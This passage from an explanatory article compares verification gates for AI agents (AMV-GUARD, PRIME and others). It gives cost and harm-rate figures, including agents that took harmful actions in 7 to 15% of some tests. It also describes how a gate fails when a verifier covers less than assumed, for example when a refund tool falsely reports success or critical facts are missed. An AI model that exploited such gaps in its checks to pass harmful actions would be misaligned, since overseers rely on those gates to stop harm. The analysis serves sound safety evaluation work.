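| Always proceed | 66.7% | 0 | 100% | 68.2% |
| Always verify | 23.7% | 1.98 | 62.7% | 74.6% |
| EnvProbe | 49.0% | 2.02 | 87.0% | 74.5% |
| CTA | 63.6% | 0.12 | 96.9% | 67.7% |
| AMV-Static | 0% | 1.84 | 38.8% | 72.3% |
| AMV-GUARD | 0% | 1.22 | 44.2% | 73.9% |

AMV-GUARD cost 34% less than AMV-Static and allowed no more harm. Always verifying cost more and was less safe because that policy didn't assess whether the remaining risk was acceptable. AMV-GUARD's harm rate of zero covers only the gate's decisions on proposed actions. When errors of planning and intent are included, 7.0% of its runs caused harm.

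The saving was smaller in AppWorld, another simulated environment, where Wang and colleagues tested only the part that decides whether to check, proceed or decline. AMV-GUARD cost 21% less than AMV-Static but completed fewer tasks (28.0% compared with 30.5%). AMV-GUARD allowed harmful actions in 7.9% of cases. The test had only 100 tasks, so the differences in completion and harm could be due to chance.

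### When a verifier covers less than the system assumes

Both methods depend on someone correctly listing what each check can establish. Suppose the shop assigns R1 to a log reader and assumes the reader has Sauron's detection and false-alarm rates. But the refund tool always reports success, even when the refund never reaches the database, so the log reader passes every job and both of its rates are zero. The shop expects the check to be worth about $48 per job, but instead loses the price of the check on each one.

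The mistake also makes the right check look too expensive. After the log reader's pass, the system calculates a 0.34% chance that the refund failed, when the chance is still 10%. Suppose a person could settle the question with a $2 lookup in the payment system. The system would skip the lookup because it would calculate an expected saving of only $1.70, when the correct figure is $50.

AMV-GUARD can make this error when one verifier covers several facts, because it treats the verifier's single answer as evidence about all of them. In the live simulation, that answer comes from the first fact on the list, so confirming a phone number could also make the system more confident that mobile service is on. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this is an approximation.

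A fact missing from the list is also dangerous, because the system will never check it. In tests with unfamiliar tools, data formats and wording, AMV-GUARD's extraction step found 92 to 96% of the critical facts, and the system allowed harmful actions in 8 to 15% of cases.

PRIME's refusal rule does not protect against a wrong entry in its ledger. Khosravi and Huo showed this when they replaced some exact checks with the language model's judgments of text passages. Unsupported conclusions rose from zero to 4.6% of 240 tasks. Asking the same model again in a fresh context and accepting only judgments that matched lowered the figure to 0.8%. This took 1.2 extra model calls per task and lowered the average score from 57.5 to 55.1, because 46 of the 65 judgments it blocked had been correct.

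Wrong routes cause the same problem even when every observation is accurate. In another test, a model turned a US regulation on reporting clinical-trial results into routes for PRIME but omitted the rule that certain certificates extend the deadline. A script that followed these routes reached 70 unsupported conclusions on 1,999 trial records, and 55 of those conclusions involved such a certificate. More checks along the same routes could not have corrected these 55, because none of the routes included a check for the certificate.

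The shop could discover in advance that the log reader's coverage is wrong by cancelling test refunds, as suggested earlier. Running 49 faulty and 49 sound versions, as Sanayei and colleagues did for each kind of fault, would cost about $21 at Sauron's price, not counting the work of preparing them. That is less than a twentieth of the hypothetical loss from one missed refund.
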